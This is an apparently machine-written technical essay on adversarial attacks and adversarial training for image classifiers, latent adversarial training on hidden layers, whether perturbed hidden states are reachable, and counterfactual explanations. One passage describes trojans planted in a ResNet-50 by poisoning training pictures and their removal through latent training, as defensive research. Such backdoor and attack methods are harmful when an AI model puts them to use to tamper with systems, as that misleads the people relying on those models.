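# Counterfactual changes to the hidden features of adversarially trained networks, and the case for preserving natural features

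## Hidden features, adversarial training and counterfactuals

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers that each turn one set of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the scores match the labels on example pictures. An attacker can often make such a network choose the wrong class by changing every pixel by an amount too small for most people to notice. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, uses pictures altered in this way to train the network.

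Researchers can probe a network by changing the input image. They can also keep the image fixed and overwrite some of the network's hidden features to see how the output changes. Overwriting gives finer control, but it may put the network in a state that no image could produce.

### Cutting the network in two

A network f can be split at any layer l. The function f_l maps a picture X to the output of that layer, and f_l+ maps that output to the output of the network, so f(X) = f_l+(f_l(X)). *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022) uses this notation and splits the network at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each of these numbers is an activation, and the grid of activations from one filter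 is a channel.

The word "feature" has more than one meaning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that maps an input to a real number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies this definition inside the network by treating each unit in the layer before the final classifier as a feature, whose value on a given picture is the unit's activation. Work on hidden features often uses "features" to mean all the activations at layer l, which is what "natural features" and "adversarial features" mean below.

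### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given a picture that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid picture within a chosen distance ε of it that the network puts in a different class. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit for small pictures is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

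The most popular way to search inside that limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and L the loss, which increases as the network assigns less probability to the label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss, α sets the size of the change, and Π moves the result back within the limit if it falls outside.

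Normally y is the true label, so the attacker knows the right answer. This is reasonable for measuring robustness, where the aim is to find the worst case. But it also makes the perturbation depend on the label, so anything computed from the attacked picture may carry information about the label, as later experiments confirm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported a related problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. When they trained networks against a one-step attack with a large limit, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produced, an effect known as label leaking. Those networks did poorly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to PGD.

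PGD can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein trace this to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Dividing one defended network's final scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made PGD work again. Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an existing gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy (the share of pictures classified correctly under attack) than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. PGD and AutoAttack are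 still the ordinary tests, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under both at 8/255.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the most damaging permitted perturbation δ for each picture, and the outer minimization seeks parameters that keep the loss low on the perturbed pictures. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch, then updates the parameters on the perturbed pictures as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss still fell steadily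 in experiments.

Adversarial training gives partial protection and lowers accuracy on clean (unattacked) pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Results have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, which averaged 87.49% on clean pictures and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust of them scored 93.6% and 75.28%. The defended models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

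Perfect robustness may not be a sensible target at this limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that a small group of people were 25% less accurate on attacked images that had defeated its best model than on the clean versions. Average human accuracy under attack is about 90% in the same study. The best networks are still far less accurate than people, and much of the interest in hidden features comes from trying to explain this gap.

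### Natural features, adversarial features and the difference between them

Take a picture X and its attacked version X_adv, and run both as far as layer l. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, name the results as follows:

F_natural = f_l(X)

F_adv = f_l(X_adv)

Z = F_adv − F_natural

Z is the feature variation, the change that the attack causes in the activations at that layer. Suppose that layer l has only two activations, and that f_l+ outputs "cat" when the first is larger and "dog" when the second is larger. A photograph of a cat gives F_natural = (3, 1). The attacked photograph gives F_adv = (2, 3), so Z = (−1, 2), and the output changes to "dog".

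Adding only half of Z to the natural features gives (2.5, 2), which f_l+ classifies as "cat". Known pictures produced the two states on either side, (3, 1) and (2, 3), but (2.5, 2) was only calculated, and there may or may not be a picture that would produce it. Many networks set negative activations to zero, and at a layer that does this, no picture could produce Z itself, because one of its values is −1.

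### Robust and non-robust features

Why should a tiny change to the pixels move the hidden features so far? One influential answer is that the network relies on patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can easily overturn. Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and with every feature scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

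E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if a correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive ρ but does not meet the robust condition for any γ ≥ 0. Suppose a feature has an average correlation of 0.4 with the label. If an attacker can push its value by 0.1 against the label, the correlation falls to 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can push it by 0.6, the correlation falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

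Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set using the hidden activations of an adversarially trained network. For each original picture, they took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the layer before the classifier nearly matched those of the original. A fresh network trained on these pictures without adversarial attacks had good accuracy and substantial robustness on the real test set. When they matched activations from an undefended network instead, the fresh network kept good accuracy but had almost no robustness. So robustness depends on which features the data make available as well as on the training procedure.

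The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to constructed attacks that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. It argues that if they matched natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

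Robust and non-robust features are also defined differently inside the network. In their 2022 paper, Kim and colleagues sort channels by how much random noise each can take while the network still predicts the right label, which is a milder test than a worst-case perturbation. For one network on CIFAR-10 under PGD, accuracy was 44.71% with all channels, 99.38% with only the robust ones and 20.64% with only the non-robust ones. Keeping only the robust channels also raised accuracy on clean pictures, from 79.73% to 99.87%. The procedure fits the noise levels to each picture using a loss that includes its true label, so some of the gain probably comes from the label's influence on which channels are chosen. The results are therefore weak evidence that a defended network could find those channels unaided.

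### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

In work on explaining automated decisions, a counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible, which makes it sound much like an adversarial example. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, observes that the same method can generate both. He distinguishes them by their relation to the true label and by how far each may be from the original input.

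Economists and statisticians instead use "counterfactual" to mean the outcome that the same person would have had under a different treatment, such as what a worker would have earned with more years of schooling. Nobody can observe this outcome, and simply comparing workers with different amounts of schooling is misleading because ability and family background affect both schooling and pay. Kim and colleagues recall how the economist David Card dealt with this problem by using the distance to the nearest college, which affects schooling but has no obvious direct effect on earnings. Such a variable is called an instrument.

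Researchers who study the inner workings of networks use "counterfactual" for a hidden state that they set themselves. In activation patching, for instance, they replace some of the activations at layer l with activations from another run, then examine what the rest of the network, f_l+, outputs from the new state.

The 2023 method of Kim and colleagues belongs with this last group. Its counterfactual is the hidden state F_natural + g(Z), where a small trained network g supplies a worst-case change. The method writes this state directly at layer l, so no altered image lies behind it. The method's economics vocabulary, with F_adv as the "treatment" and Z as the "instrument", can wrongly suggest that there is one.

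### Where natural activations lie

Running a natural photograph through f_l produces a state, which can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per activation. The support of the natural activations is, roughly, the set of states that natural photographs can produce. The space has thousands of axes, and these points fill very little of it. They tend to gather on something like a thin, curved sheet, which researchers call a manifold, and a state away from it is off-manifold.

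Patching even one activation can move a hidden state outside the region of natural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two activations, where the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one picture gives the state (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives the patched state (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Both values are normal on their own, but no natural picture has them together. The same thing can happen with a region of almost any shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

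A hidden state can be off-manifold and still be reachable, meaning that some input produces it. F_adv is always reachable because the attacked picture produces it, even if no ordinary photograph gives similar activations. A state that researchers set by hand may not be reachable from any input. Grant and colleagues note that experiments of this kind assume the states they create are realistic for the network, and that researchers often leave this assumption untested, even when they multiply feature values by as much as 15.

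A researcher can change a hidden state at will, and the rest of the network, f_l+, returns class probabilities for any numbers of the right shape, so the result may not reflect how the network treats pictures. Kim and colleagues worry that a freely chosen state could be an "imaginary feature", so they keep F_natural in every counterfactual.

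## What changes when the perturbation moves from the input to a hidden layer

Changing the hidden features directly gives an attacker more freedom than changing the picture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pixel-space attacks, which change pixel values, from latent-space attacks, which change a network's hidden, or latent, representations. Training a network against latent-space attacks, called latent adversarial training, has improved robustness in several experiments. Why it works is less clear, since many of the hidden states it trains on may never occur.

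### The reachable set and the ball

For a picture X and a pixel limit ε, the reachable set at layer l is

R(X) = { f_l(X′) : X′ is a valid picture within ε of X }

An attack on the picture searches this set. Latent adversarial training usually searches a ball of some radius r around the natural features instead:

B(X) = { F_natural + d : ‖d‖ ≤ r }

Both searches maximize the loss L(f_l+(F), y) over states F and differ only in the set of candidates. If the ball contains the whole reachable set, a network that is correct everywhere in the ball is also correct on every permitted picture. Mathematicians call this enlarged problem a relaxation. In practice, latent training does not guarantee correctness on every permitted picture, because PGD does not always find the worst state and the ball may be too small to contain the reachable set.

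The ball also contains many states outside the reachable set. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while an early layer of a typical wide network for this dataset has 160 channels of 32 × 32, or 163,840 activations. Pictures can vary in at most 3,072 independent directions, so almost every direction in that layer's space leads away from the states that pictures produce. Deeper layers can have fewer activations than the picture has values, but the pixel limit and the operations between the layers still restrict which states a picture can reach.

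If the input could take any value, whether every hidden state is reachable would depend on the architecture. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that simple two-layer networks with common activation functions are not surjective for a non-negligible share of parameter settings, meaning that some outputs have no input that produces them. But any continuous function becomes surjective when wrapped in pre-layer normalization, a standard component of language models that rescales the input to a fixed size, applies the function, then adds the original input to the result. The function's contribution stays bounded while the added input can be as large as needed, so the sum can reach any point. A change of 8/255 per pixel can't make the input that large, so unreachable states remain a concern for image classifiers with or without pre-layer normalization.

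### An example with two hidden units

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so at least one of the two units is always zero. The reachable states form an L on a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. Positive inputs give the points from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and negative inputs give the points from (0, 0) to (0, 1).

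At x = 0.95, the natural features (a, b) are (0.95, 0). An input change of up to 0.1 can move x anywhere from 0.85 to 1, the top of its range, and b stays at 0. A hidden change of 0.1 can raise b alone, giving (0.95, 0.1). No input produces this state, because a is positive only when x is positive and b only when x is negative.

If a later unit computes c = ReLU(a + b − 1), then c is 0 for every permitted input, because a + b equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. At (0.95, 0.1), however, c is 0.05. If the network gives c a large weight in the score for a wrong class, an attack on the hidden layer can change the decision even though no permitted input can. Latent training would then correct a unit that never affects a real prediction.

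But suppose a faulty sensor delivers x = 1.05. The hidden state is (1.05, 0), and c is again 0.05. The hidden attack exposed a real fault, although it used a state that never occurs. An attack confined to permitted inputs would have missed this fault. Much of the case for or against latent training depends on how often real networks have such faults.

### Regions that fit the reachable set more closely

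Instead of a ball, researchers who want to prove that a network is robust use a region calculated from the pixel limits that certainly contains the reachable set. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes a common procedure, which finds a lower and an upper bound for each activation, layer by layer. In the example at x = 0.95, the bounds are 0.85 to 1 for a and exactly 0 for b, which excludes the troublesome state. The bounds are looser near zero. At x = 0.05, an input change of up to 0.1 lets x run from −0.05 to 0.15, so the bounds are 0 to 0.15 for a and 0 to 0.05 for b. The resulting box includes (0.15, 0.05), which no input produces.

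Extra states of this kind make the test stricter than it needs to be. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses an outer region to detect every adversarial example within the limit, but may also flag harmless pictures. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) combines calculated bounds with attacks on hidden layers, and reports that strong hidden attacks are easy to find when the bounds are loose. Training against these attacks layer by layer improved provable robustness, although training against input attacks alone already gave competitive results.

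*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) calculates only part of the reachable set, which is faster than a complete analysis, and uses that part for adversarial training. This avoids unreachable states but leaves out some reachable ones.

### Latent training on top of adversarial training

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, asked whether a network that resists attacks on its input also resists attacks that start at a hidden layer. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a network split at layer l,

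Lip(f) ≤ Lip(f_l+) · Lip(f_l)

If the first part at most doubles distances and the second at most triples them, the whole network multiplies them by at most 6. Making the second part less sensitive therefore lowers the bound for the whole network. The bound can be far too high, though, and Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that a robust network need not have robust parts. In the two-unit example, an extreme case, if distance means the largest change in any one value, the constants are 1 for the hidden layer and 2 for c, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 0, because c never changes on permitted inputs.

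A limit of 8/255 has no obvious meaning at a hidden layer, so Kumari and colleagues based the radius on how far image attacks move the activations there:

r ∝ average over pictures of the largest absolute value in Z

This gives the hidden attack a realistic size but does little to restrict its direction. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, Z was (−1, 2), so its largest absolute value was 2. A ball that lets each activation move by up to 2 from the natural features (3, 1) includes (1, 3), where "dog" leads by 2, compared with 1 after the image attack. In a real layer, the hidden attack can move thousands of activations by an amount that the image attack reached in only one. Because r is based on an average, the features of some attacked pictures can also fall outside the ball.

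With limits set this way, adversarially trained networks were less accurate on every dataset under hidden attacks than under image attacks. Accuracy generally fell as the attack moved deeper into the network, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, 2023) likewise concludes that ordinary adversarial training does not sufficiently prepare a network for attacks on intermediate layers.

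Kumari and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this weakness through the pixels. Their attack finds a damaging hidden state, adjusts the picture until its activations come close to that state, and repeats the two steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under 10-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The new attack did better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it reduced accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD. For the photographs, the weakness at hidden layers therefore led to hardly any additional damage through pixels. This could be because many of the damaging hidden states were unreachable, but a poor search for matching pictures would give the same result.

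*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) had more success with a network that turns the hidden features of an ordinary picture into an adversarial picture. Its pictures succeeded against one defended CIFAR-10 classifier 43.2% of the time, compared with 13.94% for an earlier generator that started from the picture itself. But *AdvGAN++* generated its pictures against an undefended version of the classifier, so the result shows how well the attacks transfer. It doesn't show that the defended version had a weak hidden layer.

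The training method of Kumari and colleagues fine-tunes a network that has already had ordinary adversarial training. For each batch, PGD first finds a damaging change δ to the pictures. It then finds a damaging change d to the natural features of the clean pictures, within the radius r. The network's parameters are updated to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses:

ω · L(f(X + δ), y) + (1 − ω) · L(f_l+(F_natural + d), y)

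The best value of ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which gives the hidden attack four-fifths of the weight. Two passes through the CIFAR-10 training set raised accuracy under 10-step PGD to 53.84%, compared with 47.12% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives the results at the best layer for each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into nine. PGD used 10 steps for the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, 8 for Restricted ImageNet and 40 for MNIST.

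| Dataset | Under PGD, ordinary fine-tuning | Under PGD, latent training | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

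Random noise at the hidden layer left CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD at 46.99%, so the gain depended on searching for damaging directions. A one-step hidden attack raised accuracy only to 48.83%, so the quality of the search mattered too.

### Did the gain survive stronger attacks?

Most of latent training's advantage remained under stronger attacks. With 100 steps of PGD, Kumari and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 53.04% for latent training and 46.19% for ordinary fine-tuning, a gap of 6.85 points. The latent-trained network also did better in their tests with attacks that do not use the network's gradients. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the published model and found a robust accuracy of 49.12%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% in the same test, 5.08 points lower.

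Croce and Hein did not test the control model, which had received ordinary fine-tuning, so this comparison differs slightly from the original. The model of Mądry and colleagues is a reasonable substitute because its previously reported accuracy of 47.04% was almost the same as the control's 47.12%.

The separate parts of AutoAttack also suggest why the earlier figure was too high. The latent-trained model kept 51.80% accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 49.15% against the version that compares class scores directly. For the model of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were much closer, at 44.75% and 44.28%. Latent training had apparently made the network more robust in general, but also somewhat harder to attack with cross-entropy in particular. This problem was mild by the standards of the time. Another defence from 2019, which restricts where hidden features may lie, fell from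 a reported 32.32% to 0.28% under AutoAttack.

The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, ranked the latent-trained model 76th for CIFAR-10 in April 2026. The top model scored 73.71%, and its developers used a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images. Researchers have since found other uses for latent training. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) uses hidden perturbations to make adversarial training with a fast one-step attack more reliable.

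### Failures that developers did not search for

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give a different reason for perturbing hidden features. They want to fix failures whose triggers the developers do not know, and argue that these may be easier to set off from inside the network than by searching the enormous space of inputs. They do not expect anyone to attack the hidden layer of a deployed network. They accept that real inputs cannot produce all hidden states, but regard this as an advantage, because a search not limited to known kinds of input change may activate the same faulty part of the network that an unknown kind would.

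The image test used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, with eight trojans implanted by tampering with some of its ImageNet training pictures. A trojan makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. Four of the triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, and four were natural features already present in some photographs. The network was then fine-tuned on clean pictures for one pass through the data, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random hidden perturbations. None of these methods had access to the triggers. The latent attack changed the activations after the last block of convolutional layers, just before the network averages each channel into one number.

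The tests covered clean pictures, pictures with the eight triggers, and pictures altered by 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Casper and colleagues repeated the training with different perturbation limits and saved the network at several points in each run. They plotted clean accuracy against robustness for every saved version and drew curves through the best trade-offs. Every point on these curves came from a version with latent training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, latent training gave a 68% greater improvement in the area under the curve for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and a 1.5% greater improvement for the natural-feature trojans.

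These percentages compare improvements in area, so they do not mean that accuracy rose by 68 points, and the advantage on natural-feature trojans is very small. The curves also show the best of many runs. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by looking for high clean and robust performance, and they found latent training less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. A developer who really did not know what failures to expect would have less to guide these choices. (Results on language models were more mixed.)

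Still, ordinary adversarial training did surprisingly badly, leaving most versions of the network less robust to the held-out attacks than before. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found a similar limitation with milder changes. They fine-tuned image classifiers on pictures with common corruptions, such as blurring. The classifiers improved on new pictures with the same kinds of corruption but not on kinds that were absent from training. Gao and colleagues did not try latent training, so their result is stronger evidence for this limitation than for latent training as a way to overcome it.

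### Choosing the layer and the limit

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) gives the most detailed recent results on these choices for image classifiers. The method learns one hidden perturbation for each class and adds it to the activations of every picture in that class. PGD looks for a perturbation that increases the loss for classes with below-average accuracy, and for one that reduces the loss for the other classes, which makes their training examples easier. On CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network, the method's error on ordinary test pictures was 21.92%, compared with 24.56% for standard training and 23.28% for Manifold Mixup, which trains on hidden states partway between those of two real pictures.

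Li also tested classifiers on picture styles or sources not seen in training, this time using only perturbations that increase the loss. Accuracy was 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than with standard training on four benchmarks, and 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than with the best competing method. This fits the idea that damaging hidden states can stand in for unfamiliar inputs. But Li did not test robustness to adversarial attacks, so the results cannot be compared directly with those of Kumari and colleagues.

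The best layer in Li's experiments was near the end of the network but not at the very end. Kumari and colleagues also found that the benefit grew with depth and then declined on CIFAR-10. Choosing at random among four layers at each training step worked almost as well as using the best one, with 53.50% robust accuracy compared with 53.84%. Li suggests that a fairly deep layer represents meaningful properties of the picture while leaving enough of the network after it to learn from the perturbation. *DeepDefense* (2025), however, finds that the first layer contributes most to robustness on CIFAR-10 when the gradients at a layer are trained to align with its features, without perturbing those features.

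There is no agreed way to set the limit. Li makes it smaller at earlier layers, since the rest of the network can amplify a change made there, and picks the values by testing on held-out data. Performance was stable for base limits from 0.05 to 0.3 and worsened above 0.5. Researchers training language models also set limits by hand. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0, each at four layers. These values are hard to compare across networks, because activations can be ten times larger in one network than in another. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the limit by how much each activation normally varies, but saw no clear difference. They say the size of a hidden perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

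To limit unrealistic states, Casper and colleagues clip each altered activation to the range of unaltered activations in the current batch of pictures. This prevents extreme values but not impossible combinations. In the two-unit example, a batch containing x = 0.95 and x = −0.5 has a range of 0 to 0.95 for a and 0 to 0.5 for b. The impossible state (0.95, 0.1) is inside both ranges, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

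### Do unreachable states waste robustness?

Training a network to behave correctly in impossible hidden states may make it worse on real pictures, because it uses limited capacity that real pictures also need. Clean accuracy on Restricted ImageNet fell by about two points with latent training, and a limit above 0.5 was harmful in Li's experiments. The image attack of Kumari and colleagues also suggests that much of the weakness they measured at hidden layers can't be exploited by changing pixels.

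Yet latent training improved robustness to image attacks, and clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets rose slightly. This may be because the same weights process reachable and unreachable states, so making them less sensitive to changes in one often makes them less sensitive to changes in the other. Latent training also helped with failures on held-out attacks and patch trojans that ordinary adversarial training left in place or made worse. The evidence so far suggests that including unreachable states does little harm when the perturbation limit is well chosen.

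The benefit might still have come entirely from hidden states that an image could produce. Kumari and colleagues and Casper and colleagues compared attacks on the hidden layer with attacks on the image, but did not measure how many of their altered states were reachable in this way. To test this directly, one could train two networks with the same limit on the size of the hidden perturbation, letting one attack use any state within that limit and restricting the other to states that some image comes close to producing.

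## When an altered feature combination is plausible, and when it misleads

A hidden state may be unlike anything that ordinary photographs produce, even if some image comes close to producing it. Researchers who generate counterfactual images face a similar problem, because an image can change a classifier's decision without looking like a real photograph. They have developed ways to judge such images, but only some of these work for hidden states.

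### Judging a counterfactual picture

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, describe the ideal counterfactual picture as valid (the classifier confidently chooses the desired class), visually plausible, and close to the original. An adversarial example is valid and close, but it does not show a person what would make a cat more like a dog. An unrelated photograph of a dog is valid and plausible, but it differs from the cat in almost every way, so comparing the two explains little.

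Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, start from a list of such requirements and combine several mechanisms to meet them. One requirement in this line of work is that only a few meaningful things should change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures this as

sparsity = (√d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

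Here Δ is the difference between the two pictures' activations in a separate encoder network, and d is the number of activations. ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and ‖Δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of Δ. If d is 4, the score is 1 when only one activation changes and 0 when all four change equally. The same work shows two attempts per method for sixteen randomly chosen portraits and marks every attempt that failed to change the decision, which gives a fairer impression than a selection of successes.

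### Attacks that leave the image manifold and attacks that stay on it

Plausibility is harder to measure, because nobody has a formula for the set of natural photographs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by building a dataset with a known manifold. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A program called a decoder turns the settings of these transformations into a picture. The distance from an attacked picture to the manifold is then its distance to the nearest picture the decoder can make of the same letter in the same font.

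Stutz and colleagues attacked small convolutional classifiers by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The picture on the manifold nearest to the attacked one was almost always the original, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. The result was similar on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with a flat surface through each picture's 50 nearest neighbours.

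This is good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but the right angle is not surprising, because the pictures have 784 pixels and the decoder has only six transformation settings. A random change to the pixels would have only about 9% of its length along the six corresponding directions. The limit was almost ten times the 8/255 that is usual for small photographs.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the settings instead of the pixels:

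max over ζ of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with each part of ζ at most 0.3 in size

Here dec is the decoder and z is the code, or list of settings, that produces the original picture. For real datasets, they trained a generator for each class to serve as the decoder. A new picture counted as an on-manifold adversarial example only if it fooled the classifier while its original label remained the most probable one. Without the label requirement, the attack could draw a 6 in place of a 5, and the classifier's correct answer would count as a mistake.

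On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and their changes made sense to a person. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another the collar of a pullover. As the training set grew and the error on ordinary test pictures fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success of pixel attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes on plausible pictures. Training on them improved accuracy, especially with little training data.

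The benefit depended on the decoder. It was large for the fonts, smaller for EMNIST and slight for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). On CelebA (celebrity portraits), most of the supposedly on-manifold pictures were not very realistic. A method that keeps counterfactuals on a learned manifold is therefore limited by the quality of its model of that manifold.

### Readable pictures from adversarially trained classifiers

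Adversarially training the classifier can also make counterfactual pictures more plausible, without a generator. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) repeatedly adjusted the pixels of an image to raise the score of a chosen class. This produced recognizable objects when the classifier was adversarially trained, whereas with an undefended classifier it tends to produce an adversarial example. They used a single classifier per dataset to generate pictures, fill in missing parts, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen blurred images.

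Why this works is unsettled, and *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts two explanations. One is that adversarial training makes a classifier learn more high-level features, so that its outputs can be turned back into images. The other is that the training keeps the classifier's gradients closer to the image manifold. In either case, the gradients are useful outside the classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses them to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, and gets better images than with an ordinary classifier.

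*Counterfactual Training* (2026) credits Augustin, Meinke and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) with finding that counterfactual explanations tend to be more meaningful when the classifier is more robust. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), by Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, treats robustness as a requirement for methods that change pixels directly. Earlier methods of this kind also altered irrelevant parts of the background. Boreiko and colleagues restricted the search to sparse changes, which made the results more specific to the target class. Their counterfactual images also showed that some ImageNet classifiers relied on spurious features, which merely tend to appear alongside the object.

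A robust classifier's counterfactuals explain only that classifier, and most deployed classifiers are not robust. Luu and colleagues combine a diffusion model with attacks on an ordinary classifier, so they don't need a robust one. But much of the plausibility then comes from the diffusion model, so the picture may look convincing even if the classifier responded to something else.

### Why these tests do not carry over to hidden states

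Validity is easy to check at a hidden layer, but it is little evidence that the altered features are plausible, since f_l+ returns class scores for any hidden state. Closeness is harder to check because distances between activations have no fixed meaning.

The cat-and-dog network described earlier had F_natural = (3, 1) and F_adv = (2, 3), which are about 2.2 apart. If we multiply the first activation by 10 and divide the weights that use it by 10, the network gives every picture the same scores as before, but the two states become (30, 1) and (20, 3), about 10.2 apart. The same attack now appears more than four times as large. Dividing each activation by how much it normally varies would remove this arbitrary difference. It would not show how large a change makes the state unrealistic, since the rest of the network may respond strongly to one small change and not at all to another.

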